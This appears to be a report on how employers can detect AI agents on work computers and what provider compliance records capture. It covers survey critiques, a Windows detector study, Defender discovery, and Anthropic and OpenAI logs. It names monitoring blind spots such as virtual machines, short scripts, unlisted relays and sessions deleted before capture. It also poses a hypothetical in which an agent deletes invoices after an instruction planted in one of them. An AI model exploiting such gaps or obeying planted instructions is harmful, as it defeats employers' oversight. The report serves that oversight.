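In Neon Cyber's *Concern to Control* (2026), 69.8% of leaders claim "event-level visibility" into the AI tools employees use, which would mean seeing individual actions and not just a list of tools. Yet 92.9% acknowledge at least one blind spot. Both can be true, since a leader can see most events and know about a gap. A more serious problem is that at least three-quarters of the leaders who claim visibility most strongly also believe that employees sometimes use AI tools anonymously. Neon infers that these leaders mostly see approved use by signed-in users. That is plausible, although software on a company laptop can sometimes tie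 an anonymous session to the device.

Neon Cyber's *Security Leaders Underestimate AI Data Leaks by Nearly 3X, New Research Finds* (2026) gives the comparison for four kinds of data:

| Data put into an AI tool | Workers who reported it | Leaders' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial information | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Sensitive or regulated data | 20.3% | 14.2% |
| Source code or scripts | 13.2% | 8.3% |
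| Credentials and API keys | 11.0% | 11.8% |

The headline comes from the first row, which has the largest gap. Neon asked about seven categories, and workers reported more than leaders expected in only three. With samples this small, the gaps for regulated data and source code could be due to chance.

The 8.9% is probably the share of leaders who picked financial information from a list of things they believed employees had put into AI tools. Neon describes it as leaders' estimate of the share of workers who had done this. But 15 of the 169 leaders is 8.9%, and the other three figures match 24, 14 and 20 leaders. If the figures were averages of 169 separate guesses, all four would match whole numbers of leaders by chance less than once in a thousand times. If they are shares of leaders, the table compares the share of workers who did something with the share of leaders who thought it happened,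 and "nearly three times" has no clear meaning.

Even if the 8.9% were a true estimate, workers and leaders might have been describing different groups of people. Everyone in the worker survey already used AI at work, according to Neon Cyber's *Quantifying Shadow AI Risk in the Browser* (2026), while leaders may have been thinking of all their staff. If about half of employees use AI, as Gallup found, 25.6% of users is roughly 13% of employees, and much of the gap disappears. The table also doesn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones, so some of the use it counts may be what the company intended, such as an accountant pasting a budget into its licensed assistant.

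Neon says the match on credentials is close because security teams already log and replace them. That could be right, but leaders did not underestimate three other categories either, and Neon does not show that security teams monitor those equally well.

Okta's March survey compared the 90% of executives who were confident in their visibility with the 52% of workers who had ever used an AI tool without explicit approval. This comparison has a simpler flaw, which is that a security team can see tools it hasn't approved. It may know, for example, that half the sales department uses an unapproved chatbot. The 52% is decent evidence that unapproved use is common among knowledge workers who use AI, but not that executives can't see it.

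A trustworthy survey would recruit leaders and workers from the same organisations and choose the workers at random, including those who never use AI. It would ask both groups about the same behaviour over the same period. For example, leaders would estimate what percentage of their staff had put company financial data into an unapproved AI tool in the past three months, and workers would say anonymously whether they had. Questions about agents should describe what the program does, such as clicking, typing or changing files on a work computer, and name the main products, because people disagree about what counts as an agent.

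The researchers would also need to publish the full questionnaire and response rates, and preferably have nothing to sell. Because workers may still hide what they did or not realise they are using an agent, the researchers would have to compare both sets of answers with device records at some of the companies, with suitable privacy protections. That would also test whether the leaders who claim event-level visibility can produce records of the events.

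## Can an organisation find the agents running on its computers?

An organisation can find most well-known agents on the computers it manages if it runs software there that looks for them. The software will often miss agents that employees have written as short scripts, and it can't find agents on employees' private laptops or in a provider's cloud. Finding an agent here means learning that it is installed or running, on which computer and for which user. Learning what the agent then did is harder and depends on other records.

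Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, review the possible detection methods and test an open-source detector they wrote for Windows. Their results suggest that noticing unusual activity is easier than telling an agent apart from ordinary software that does the same things.

### Where an organisation can look

Many companies route employees' web traffic through a proxy, a server that passes requests on to the internet and can log or block them. Software then compares the logged addresses with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, including AI services and MCP servers, but the software can't discover applications that aren't in it. This method works well for finding out who visits ChatGPT's website, but less well for agents. The log shows that a laptop connected to Anthropic but not which program made the connection, so an approved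 assistant and an unapproved script can leave the same entry.

An agent can also use a model without contacting the company that made it. Aggregators such as OpenRouter resell many companies' models through a single address, and a relay forwards requests under its own domain name. The log then contains the name of the aggregator or relay, which may not be in the catalogue.

Encryption hides what an agent sends, but the name of the server it contacts has usually been visible. Encrypted Client Hello, a standard published in March 2026, hides the name too. An observer may still learn the name from the server's numeric address or from DNS queries, the lookups that turn a name into an address.

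Researchers have also used the size and timing of encrypted packets to identify agents and reconstruct AI responses. One system that Canale and Soulis cite could recognise which agent had produced a recording of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1). Another reconstructed 27% of an AI assistant's responses. To use such methods, an employer would need a recording point on the network and a trained model for each agent, and it would get only a probability that isn't linked to any program or user. Even if the employer only wanted to know which tool employees were running, the technique could also reveal what they discuss with the AI.

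The office proxy doesn't cover a laptop that an employee uses at home unless the company has installed a proxy client on it. It also doesn't capture an agent's requests to a local model, wherever the laptop is, because a program such as Ollama runs the model on the laptop itself and the requests never cross the network.

A software inventory doesn't depend on the network. Security software compiles it every few hours from the Windows registry and the files on disk, so it can list Claude Desktop or Ollama on a laptop anywhere. But it shows only that a program is installed, not whether anyone uses it. It also misses anything without an installer, such as an agent written as a script of a few dozen lines. It can also miss MCP servers. Canale and Soulis report that the security company Snyk examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server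 installed, with some outside the central inventory.

Continuous process logging is more promising for short scripts. EDR products and Microsoft's Sysmon record each program as it starts and the connections it opens, and can also record the server names it looks up. A security team could write a rule that raises an alert when a program looks up an AI service and then starts a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Such a rule could catch an agent that runs for only five seconds. It would need a list of AI services, and it would miss an agent that uses a local model, because that agent has no outside service to look up. The company also has to store and search a large volume of logs. Canale and Soulis recommend this method as a complement to their own but did not test it.

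Companies that manage their employees' browsers can install a plugin that reports AI use in those browsers. Okta's *Discover and assess AI agents* lists a plugin as its source of information on unsanctioned AI in the browser. Browser monitoring can count prompts and extensions, as in the LayerX data, but a plugin covers only the browser it runs in.

Some agents run on the laptop but outside its main operating system. WSL 2, a Windows feature, runs Linux in a virtual machine, and the programs and connections inside it don't appear in the tables that a detector on Windows reads. The same is true of other virtual machines, including the one where Cowork runs code, unless the company installs a sensor inside. An inventory may show that the virtual machine exists, but not which agent is running in it.

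The company normally has no inventory, process log or plugin on an employee's private laptop. It can see the laptop's traffic if the employee connects to the office network, and the company's online services may log a sign-in from an unfamiliar device. An agent that runs in a provider's cloud leaves no programs or files on the laptop, so Canale and Soulis exclude it from the scope of their detector.

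### The traces that different agents leave

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a Windows computer into six layers:

- **Software identity:** the program's name, location and publisher.
- **Runtime structure:** the command that started the program, and the other programs it has started.
- **Network:** its open connections and the services at the other end.
- **Installation:** records of installed programs, packages and extensions.
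- **Configuration:** settings folders, lists of MCP servers and the presence of keys for AI services.
- **History:** traces that Windows or the agent keeps of past use.

They also divide agents and related software into nine classes. The table's last column lists the layers they rate as a primary source of evidence for each class.

| Class | Examples | Where the main evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All layers except installation |
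| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop with Cowork, ChatGPT and Codex apps | All layers except runtime |
| AI code editors | Cursor, Windsurf | All layers except runtime |
| Agents inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Local model programs | Ollama, LM Studio | All six layers |
| Agentic browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
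| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime, network |
| Supporting software | MCP servers, relays, automated browsers | Runtime, configuration |

The classes overlap. Claude Code, for example, can run as an extension inside another company's editor and start MCP servers of its own.

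Two agents on the laptop examined in the paper left very different amounts of evidence. Claude Code left traces in all six layers, including two versions of an editor extension, a settings folder and the shells it had started. A home-made Python agent left only an open connection and a shell. After that script stops, Windows may still have a record that Python ran, but the record wouldn't identify the agent, because many other programs also use Python. A company that searches for product names can therefore be good at finding agents its staff download but bad at finding those they write themselves or have an agent write for them.

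### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Canale and Soulis argue that security software can't reliably detect agents by their behaviour. Agents keep a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages, which seems like a recognisable pattern, but ordinary programs do the same. Security software has long caught unknown malware by its behaviour, for example when a word processor suddenly starts a shell. If this worked for agents, a detector could find them without a list of products.

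A short Python script that sends a request to Anthropic's API every five seconds, and passes a command to a shell each time, looks from the outside like an agent. If the address is changed to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages, the script is ordinary automation. Both versions start the same shell at the same intervals and keep the same kind of encrypted connection open, so a detector that ignores the name of the service cannot tell them apart.

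The pair *x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))* describes a running program *p*. Its behaviour, *β(p)*, covers the programs it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Its identity, *ι(p)*, covers the names of products, publishers and remote services. A generic name such as python.exe counts as behaviour, because it shows what kind of program is running but not which product. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if they have the same behaviour but different identities (*β(a) = β(b)* but *ι(a) ≠ ι(b)*).

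Suppose an agent *a* and a non-agent *b* have the same *β*. A detector *f* that uses only *β* must give both the same result, so *f(a) = f(b)*. However it is tuned, it will either flag both and raise a false alarm, or flag neither and miss the agent.

Canale and Soulis call their own result trivial. Its practical importance depends on how common near-twins are. They are very common on programmers' computers. The command `npm install`, which programmers use to download packages, opens encrypted connections and can run installation scripts through a shell. The code editor VS Code keeps connections open and starts shells in its built-in terminal. An accounts department probably has fewer such programs, so simple behavioural rules might raise fewer false alarms there, but nobody appears to have measured this.

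The argument also does not rule out better behavioural detectors. A model's answer often arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command soon after the answer ends. Package downloads have a different timing pattern, so a detector that measured timing closely might separate real agents from real automation. The paper leaves that test to future work.

A connection to Anthropic shows that a program is using a model, but not that the program is an agent, because chat programs make the same connection. Canale and Soulis therefore look for a program that both contacts an AI service and starts shells or similar programs.

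### The test on one laptop

The Agent Detector program runs once an hour. It reads information that Windows already keeps, such as the list of running programs, and compares it with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. It doesn't read prompts or files, and it shows the user a notice instead of blocking anything. A scan took about 0.15 seconds.

Identifying the service at the other end of a connection is the difficult part. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its API, so a connection to that range is good evidence by itself. OpenAI, Mistral and others use content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses. For these services, the detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the server names it has looked up. This evidence is weaker, and in the test it counted only if the program had also started a shell.

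The main test had 24 cases: twelve synthetic agents, three AI components such as an MCP server by itself, and nine benign programs. The agents contacted real services with an invalid key, so no model answered. Most kept a shell open and sent it harmless commands. Three of the benign programs closely resembled agents, five did routine developer tasks such as downloading packages, and one was a loop of commands that had inherited a setting meant for AI tools.

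The study ran every case five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. Each run lasted about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The study compared Agent Detector with a detector that looked for the file names of known AI tools and with two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flagged an interpreter (a program such as Python that runs scripts) if it had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The broad rule flagged any program that met both conditions.

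The table shows how many cases each detector flagged in at least three of the five runs. The file-name detector and the two behavioural rules each scored the same with either set of rights.

| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| File names of known tools | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 |
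| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |

File names didn't help find the synthetic agents because these weren't products. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as the argument implies, along with an ordinary `npm install`. They also missed one agent that used a local model and another that drove a browser. The narrow rule missed a third agent because its interpreter had been renamed "updater.exe". Agent Detector flagged no benign programs and found all three AI components.

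The perfect score for an ordinary user is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the twelve agents appeared in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after earlier tests, in which one version flagged the benign loop of commands and the next missed all four agents whose services were behind shared addresses. They then ran the same five cases again, so, as they acknowledge, those results show that the corrections work but not how well the detector would handle new cases.

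The test also included only nine benign programs. Even if they had been a random sample of office software, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about a third. They weren't a random sample, and all of them ran on one author's laptop, which had the home edition of Windows. A company with 5,000 laptops could see many kinds of automation that the test didn't include.

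Agent Detector missed three further agents, tested separately, in every run. The first ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. The second reached its model through a relay whose address was written into the script and wasn't in the catalogue. The behavioural rules flagged this agent, but they would have flagged its twin too. The third ran inside WSL 2, where none of the detectors could detect it.

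Timing is a more general problem, because every agent in the main test had started only seconds before the scans. In another experiment, agents stayed connected to four services behind shared addresses for six minutes while the detector scanned every 15 seconds. It identified the service in 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds, because by then the services' names had expired from the DNS cache. OpenAI's expired within a minute. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss a home-made agent that opened one connection to OpenAI and kept it open all morning.

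Hourly scans are much better at finding regular users of agents than occasional ones. In one test, an agent called Anthropic every ten seconds and closed its connection in between, and Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. At that rate, at least one hourly scan would almost certainly find an agent that worked like this for eight hours. If an employee used the agent for only 20 minutes, the chance of finding it would be about one in eight, since most likely no scan would happen while it was running.

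### Agents that click, and agents in the browser

None of the twelve synthetic agents took screenshots and clicked around the desktop, so the experiment doesn't directly test agents that operate a screen. The closest was the agent that drove a browser and started no shell, which both behavioural rules missed in every run. Agent Detector caught it only because the agent connected to Anthropic's reserved addresses. If it had used OpenAI, the finding would have fallen below the detector's threshold for notifying the user.

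An agent that works by clicking may not start a shell, so a detection rule based on shell activity could miss it. For example, the agent can open a spreadsheet, change twenty cells and save the file through Excel, and a process log would show Excel saving a file.

Most employees who want such an agent will use a commercial product, which is easier to find by name. On the authors' laptop, Agent Detector correctly reported Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the Codex app as active and Claude Desktop as recently used. It also found folders left behind by three uninstalled tools. A separate script gave the same result for every tool the authors had expected, but it read the same kinds of sources, so both could miss the same things.

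But finding the product doesn't show whether an employee is using its agent. The catalogue has one entry for Claude Desktop, including Cowork, and another that covers both Codex and the ChatGPT app. An employee who asks Claude for a synonym and one who has Cowork fill in supplier forms could produce the same finding. The program's name became even less informative in July, when OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT app.

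A running program isn't proof of use either. One scan listed Cowork's virtual machine service as active even though Claude Desktop had last run 18 days earlier. Windows runs that service whether or not anyone opens the app, and Codex has a similar service. A company that counted either service as evidence of use would overstate how many employees run agents.

Browser agents are a larger gap because Agent Detector ignores all connections that come from a browser. It does so because a proxy can already monitor websites, and because every visit to ChatGPT would otherwise produce a finding. The detector can still report that Comet or a known AI extension is installed, and it can detect a browser that another program has started in automation mode. But an extension that works in the employee's ordinary Chrome window doesn't need automation mode, so the detector may show that the extension is installed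 but not that it has been filling in forms.

That leaves the proxy and the browser plugin. A proxy can show that the browser contacted Anthropic, but the log entries may look similar whether the employee was chatting with Claude or having it operate web pages. A plugin is better placed to tell the two apart because it runs inside the browser, where the clicking happens. It is unclear whether current plugins do so reliably.

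### What Microsoft Defender finds

Several security companies now offer to find agents on laptops, which suggests customers are asking for it. Okta does so through CrowdStrike's Falcon software, and Cisco's *AI Discovery* describes a live table of AI processes. Microsoft has added the feature to Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product, and documents which agents Defender can discover.

Microsoft began the preview in June 2026. Its announcement, *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026), said the preview would find more than 20 types of local agent on Windows and macOS. By the end of the month, Microsoft (2026) put the number at more than 25, including MCP servers.

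An undated overview from Microsoft lists 23 tools: six command-line agents, five desktop apps, three code editors, six editor extensions and three agents related to OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. The desktop apps include those for ChatGPT, Claude and Codex, so the list covers the main products that can operate a screen, but it doesn't include Comet or other agentic browsers. The overview and Microsoft's release notes for June mention only Windows, so a company with many Macs should check which agents Defender finds on them.

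Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so an employee who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop appears once. The total is closer to the number of users than to the number of tasks.

According to Microsoft's guide to the inventory, an entry shows the agent's version, process, device and user, and when Defender first detected it. It also shows any MCP servers that Defender has detected and whether the agent is set to approve its own actions. Security teams can use that last setting to check whether a person is still supposed to confirm what the agent does. A separate map shows which resources the agent could reach through its user's permissions. In Shteinberg's example, a ChatGPT app could reach a company's cloud storage and an encryption key through the user's account. The map does not record which files the agent opened.

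Discovery starts automatically on a Windows device if the company has enrolled the device in Defender and holds a Plan 2 licence, and if Defender's antivirus is in active mode. A company that relies on another vendor's antivirus may not meet the last condition.

A related feature, runtime protection, examines an agent's prompts, tool calls and tool responses, and can block a prompt injection before the agent acts on it. It became generally available on Windows in November, according to Microsoft's *defender news*. Supported agents include Claude Code, OpenClaw and "ChatGPT Desktop (Chat)". The word "Chat" suggests that the app's Work and Codex modes may not be protected. In June, the independent analyst Miller (2026) had called the protected range "narrow but important" in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*.

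Some agents don't report their activity to security software. For a few of these, Defender inspects the network traffic between the agent and the model, but it can read only some encrypted traffic. Appel explains in *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that the method doesn't support agents that use HTTP/3, a newer web protocol, or certificate pinning, where an agent accepts only certain security certificates.

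Microsoft also has a "Shadow AI" page for Microsoft 365 administrators. It covers only Windows devices enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's device management service. An early version could detect only one agent, OpenClaw, according to Microsoft's documentation. The later version that Canale and Soulis describe also lists ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop, Ollama and OpenCode, and can block one of the listed agents.

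All of this discovery depends on a list of products. Canale and Soulis found no mechanism in Microsoft's documentation for discovering agents that aren't products. If an analyst wrote a forty-line script to call OpenAI and rename files, Defender probably wouldn't list it as an agent, though Defender's ordinary process records might show that Python had run.

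## What do the providers' records show of an agent's session?

The fullest records an employer can get from Anthropic contain the employee's requests, Claude's replies and the tools Claude used, but no screenshots. These records are available only on Enterprise plans, and they cover work on employees' own computers only after the company turns on recording. Companies on Team plans can get a stream of events instead. OpenAI also keeps compliance logs for its Enterprise customers, but only for 30 days.

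### Statistics, events and transcripts

Usage statistics show how much a company uses an AI product. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced an analytics interface for Enterprise customers that gave daily totals for each organisation. Since 29 October, a newer interface has been able to break down token use and cost by user, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. A finance director could learn from these figures that the accounts team's use of Claude had doubled in a month, but not what the team used it for.

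The company receives streamed events as the session runs. For example, Cowork sends one when the user submits a prompt and another when a tool finishes. A session transcript is a longer record that the company retrieves afterwards.

In the earlier example, a clerk asked an agent to total some invoices and the agent also deleted eleven of them. Usage statistics would show at most that the clerk had used Claude that day. A basic event stream would also show that a tool had run, whether it had succeeded and whether the clerk had approved it. If the company had chosen to include content, the events would probably contain the delete command as well.

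The transcript could also contain what Claude had read before it deleted the files, because it includes the text of tool results. If one of the invoices contained an instruction to delete the others, that instruction could appear in the transcript. Cowork's events give only details such as the size of a tool's result and whether the tool succeeded, according to a comparison in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*.

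Anthropic also keeps an activity feed, which lists logins, file uploads, changes to settings and similar events for six years. The feed is not a record of what agents do, and Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says it contains no prompts or replies. On 24 September, Anthropic removed file names from the feed, including from older entries. An employer can see that somebody uploaded a file, but has to look up the file's name separately.

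### How Cowork's sessions entered the records

Companies could use Cowork for months before they could retrieve transcripts of its sessions. On 27 March 2026, two months after Cowork reached the Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* still stated that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not include Cowork activity. The conversation history was stored on each user's computer, and administrators could not export it centrally. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Syracuse University kept Cowork off, and its *Claude Cowork* described the missing records as the university's most critical concern.

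According to the same March page, Team and Enterprise customers could already get the event stream, but it did not replace audit logging. When Cowork left preview on 9 April, Anthropic listed OpenTelemetry monitoring as a feature of the release and added Cowork to its usage analytics, according to Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes*. By then, a company could follow Cowork's tool activity as it happened, but Anthropic had no transcripts to provide.

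In May, Anthropic announced 28 integrations that bring Compliance API data into other companies' security products. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) lists chats, uploaded files and projects as the conversation content the integrations could retrieve. A company that bought one of these products in May would therefore probably have seen its employees' chats with Claude but not their Cowork tasks.

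Anthropic began offering transcripts of Cowork sessions to Enterprise customers in the summer, as a beta feature. Its announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, is undated, but it covers Cowork on the web and on phones, which Anthropic launched on 7 July. The interface for retrieving sessions from users' computers existed by 24 September, when Anthropic took it out of beta for its Microsoft 365 add-ins, so the announcement falls between those dates. Anthropic now describes the coverage of Cowork as stable.

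Enterprise customers got Cowork on 23 January, and for more than five months they had no way to retrieve a transcript. They still can't retrieve transcripts from that period, at least for sessions that ran on employees' computers.

The records changed again in the autumn, when Anthropic began to merge Cowork with ordinary chat. Since 8 October, the part of the Compliance API that returns chats has also returned conversations from the merged product, in beta. Anthropic announced the merged product for Enterprise customers on 23 October. A company's software may now have to collect records of similar work from two places, depending on which version of Claude the employee has.

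### What a transcript contains

During a local session, the employee's app sends requests to Anthropic's servers in every round of a task. Anthropic stores these requests and Claude's responses and builds the session's transcript from them. It doesn't install anything on the laptop for this purpose. Anthropic warns that the transcript covers the requests to Claude and Claude's output, "not what occurred on the device".

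Suppose Claude writes and runs a script to rename forty files. The transcript would contain the script and anything it printed. If it printed nothing, a reader could work out the naming rule but would have no list of the files that changed. The laptop's records might show whether the script did what Claude reported.

Each transcript is linked to a user, whose email address the company can look up. The session's entry includes the product and the times of the first and last recorded requests, but no details of the device. If an employee has two laptops, the transcript alone may not show which one the agent used.

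Anthropic leaves Claude's "thinking", the text in which the model reasons before it answers, out of its records. It also leaves out the system prompt, which contains the product's background instructions to the model, and the settings of any MCP servers. Employees can save standing instructions for Cowork, and these could explain an action that nobody asked for in the conversation. Since 15 October, Enterprise customers have been able to retrieve those instructions separately, in beta.

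The transcript includes text that Claude reads through a tool, but shows only placeholders for images and PDFs. This limits what an accounts department can review, because many invoices are PDFs. If Claude opens an invoice directly, the transcript may show only that there was a document. If Claude first runs a program that prints the invoice's text, the transcript should include that text.

By default, the Compliance API cuts each tool input, and each piece of text that a tool returns, to 10,000 bytes, or a few pages of English. A company can request up to about a megabyte for each. If it builds an archive with the default setting, it might keep the start of a long script but lose a later line that deleted files.

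Some messages may be missing from the transcript or unverified. If the user cancels a request before Claude has finished its reply, the transcript doesn't contain that reply. In long sessions, the app may send Claude a condensed version of the conversation's history, and Anthropic marks the point where this happens. It also marks replies that the app sent as part of the history but that Anthropic couldn't match to anything Claude had produced. An investigator would need other evidence to treat those as Claude's words.

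Anthropic doesn't mask passwords, web addresses or personal data in transcripts, so an archive of them could become one of an employer's more sensitive collections of data.

### Clicks without pictures

The transcripts include tool calls but replace images, including screenshots, with placeholders. They probably record clicks, because every action on the screen in Anthropic's tool for developers is a tool call with its own name, such as "left_click" or "type", according to Anthropic's documentation. A reviewer should therefore be able to see the coordinates of each click, but not what was clicked.

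Without the screenshot, a click's coordinates are of little use. The button could have been "Send" or "Save draft", and resizing the window could have moved it. Claude often writes a sentence about what it is going to do, which would help show what it meant to click, but the click may have missed. Text that Claude typed would be easier to follow because the words are part of the tool call.

Connectors leave much clearer records than screen control does. When Cowork sends an email through a connector, the transcript names the connector and the tool and includes the input, which would normally contain the recipient and the message. If Claude sends the same email by clicking through a mail program, the reviewer may have to reconstruct it from coordinates and typed text. Claude controls the screen only when it has no better option, so the records are likely to be weakest for old or unusual programs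 that have no connector.

On Team and Enterprise plans, Claude can control the screen only in the merged version of chat and Cowork, and Anthropic directs customers to the chat records for conversations in that version. A company whose software retrieves only Cowork sessions could therefore miss the tasks in which Claude clicked and typed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the chat records contain each click in the same form as a session transcript would.

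Anthropic processes and collects the screenshots, according to its *What personal data will be processed by computer use*, which is about the tool for developers. When Claude works in a browser through Cowork, automated safety checks can also use the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy with its record of the check. Anthropic may therefore have a screenshot of the moment an agent went wrong, but the employer can't retrieve it through the Compliance API.

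### What the event stream sends

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* states that the event stream sends no data until an administrator enters the address of the company's collector, the server that receives the events. New sessions send events after that, but sessions already running keep their old configuration.

Even then, current versions of the desktop app leave out the text of prompts, Claude's replies and tool inputs. To include them, the company has to set a policy called "otlpContentCapture" on each device, usually through its device management software. Some older versions send this content without the policy, so a company with a mixture of versions could receive full prompts from only some of its laptops.

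Even when every kind of content is turned off, the basic events always include the user's email address and the paths of any folders the user has connected to the task. A path such as "HR/Redundancies" would reveal what an employee was working on to anyone with access to the logs. Anthropic suggests filtering the paths if folder names are sensitive.

Each event also includes an identifier for the prompt that triggered it. An analyst can use this to collect everything Claude did in response to one request, even if that involved thirty tool calls. Event numbering restarts when a paused session resumes, so the analyst needs to sort the events by time first.

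Events are more useful than a transcript for some questions. They record whether the user approved an action, rejected it, or had permissions in place that let it go ahead automatically. In the automatic mode, they can include the verdict of the classifier that checked the action. Anthropic's list of what a transcript contains doesn't mention approvals. Events can also include the name of the account logged in to the computer, which may help connect a session to a device. Events and transcripts use the same user identifiers, so a company that has both can combine them.

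The content policy doesn't apply to tasks that an employee starts on the web or in the phone app, or to scheduled tasks that run in Anthropic's cloud. These tasks send only metadata. Enterprise customers can retrieve transcripts of them, but Team customers can't. A Team customer may therefore learn that an employee ran a task from a phone but not what the employee asked for.

The stream can also miss events without anyone noticing. By default, the app sends events from the employee's own device, so a collector that is reachable only from the office network would not receive events from a laptop at home. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide warned that if a company restricted network access and had not allowed the collector's address, Cowork silently dropped the events. The app now adds that address itself when needed. If a company set up its stream in the spring, a week with few or no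 events in its old logs doesn't necessarily mean that employees weren't using agents.

### How long the records last, and which sessions are missing

Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years by default. The 30-day limit that some of its pages mention applies to organisations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the US law on health data. Other companies can shorten the six years to as little as 30 days. If they do, transcripts older than the new limit disappear from the Compliance API at once, and lengthening the period later doesn't restore them.

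Anthropic captures local sessions only while the Compliance API is on, so a session that ended earlier never appears. If a session was already running, its record starts with the first request after the API was turned on. Turning the API off leaves a gap in the records, and Anthropic warns that nobody can fill it afterward. Only the Enterprise plan's Primary Owner can turn the API on, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, so an ordinary security administrator can't do it on the day of an incident.

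Some security vendors offer to import records of a company's past activity. Forcepoint, for example, promises to do this as soon as a customer connects its product, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. The import can include chats that Anthropic still has, but not transcripts of local sessions that Anthropic never captured.

Cloud sessions may be easier to recover. Anthropic saves them to the employee's Claude account, and lists only local transcripts and the activity feed as records that depend on the API being on. A company that turns on the API today can therefore probably retrieve last month's cloud sessions, unless someone has deleted them. But on Enterprise plans, Cowork doesn't run in the cloud until an owner allows it, so many companies will have few cloud sessions.

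Whether an employee can delete the record also depends on where the work ran:

- **Local Cowork sessions:** Cowork keeps its own history on the laptop, and Anthropic has given users a way to delete sessions in the app. Anthropic's captured copy should survive this, because local transcripts have no deletion marker and stay available until their retention period ends.
- **Cloud sessions:** if the user deletes one, the Compliance API no longer returns it, and the company can't recover the transcript.
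- **Chats:** the API still lists a deleted chat and the time of its deletion, but without the content. The same presumably applies to chats in the merged version of Claude, including those in which Claude controlled the screen.

A company that needs to keep cloud sessions or chats therefore has to copy them before the employee deletes them. Even if it copies them every night, an employee could run a task in the afternoon and delete it before that night's copy. The event stream, if it is on, would at least show that the task had happened.

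An Enterprise plan doesn't cover all of an employee's Claude sessions either. Transcripts exist only for work under the employee's Enterprise account. A programmer who runs Claude Code with a separate developer key, or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, leaves no session transcript in the Compliance API. The API also leaves out Claude Code tasks that run in Anthropic's own cloud, and local sessions under a "zero data retention" arrangement, in which Anthropic agrees not to store the content.

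Reviewers can also overlook scheduled Cowork tasks that run in the cloud, because filtering the cloud sessions by employee leaves these tasks out. Anthropic lists an agent as the owner of each session and names the employee who started it in a separate field. The transcript doesn't include the task's name or schedule, so a reviewer may not realise that the same task runs every Friday.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's records

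OpenAI also provides compliance logs to Enterprise and Edu customers, who can feed them into their security software. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a customer that wants a longer history has to download them continuously.

Companies also had to change how they collect these logs this year, because OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs on 5 March and scheduled the removal of the old one for 5 June. A company that has not switched may have received no conversation logs since 5 June.

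What the logs contain when an agent operates a computer is less clear. OpenAI described several new models for computer use in Work and Codex in its release notes from mid-September to late October, but did not say there whether a company can retrieve the clicks, commands or screenshots of a task. It confirmed in October that conversations an employee locks with a PIN remain in the message logs, so locking them doesn't hide them from the employer. Since 11 September, the audit logs have also recorded changes that administrators make to Codex policies through its settings page. These entries identify who made the changes, but don't show what the agent did.

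In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent, sent no logs to the Compliance API and did not connect to SIEM systems. The agent's activity might also fall outside a company's data retention rules. OpenAI advised customers not to use Atlas with confidential or regulated data.

Atlas was off by default for Enterprise customers but on for every Business plan workspace, and that plan doesn't include the compliance logs in any case. The companies most likely to have the browser therefore had the fewest records. The release notes from mid-September to late October don't list any logging for Atlas. OpenAI may have added it at another time, so a company that allows the browser should check the current terms.

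Microsoft's Purview, a data security and compliance product, can show records from Claude alongside those from Copilot. Anthropic's list of integrations describes the Claude data as the activity feed and chat conversations, and doesn't mention Cowork sessions. The same entry says Purview gives "comprehensive visibility" of Copilot, which is too vague to show whether it records Copilot's clicks when Copilot operates a computer. Buyers should ask to see the record of a test task, for this and the other integrations. A product that gets its data only from the Compliance API can't show more than the API returns.

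### One task on four kinds of account

Suppose an employee asks Cowork to rename the invoices in a folder and email them to the company's accountant. Claude works on the company's laptop, renames the files with a script and sends the email through a connector. The table shows what the employer could later retrieve from Anthropic.

The Team column applies only if the company has set up the event stream and included all content. Without the stream, the company would have only usage statistics. The last column applies only if the company turned on both the Compliance API and the full event stream before the task began.

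An Enterprise plan with default settings gives the employer a less complete record than a well-configured Team plan. The Enterprise plan includes transcripts, but Anthropic doesn't capture this session unless the Primary Owner has turned on the API. The laptop may still have Cowork's history, and the company's mail system should have the email if the employee sent it from a work address.

| What the employer wants to see | Personal account | Team plan, full event stream | Enterprise plan, defaults | Enterprise plan, fully configured |
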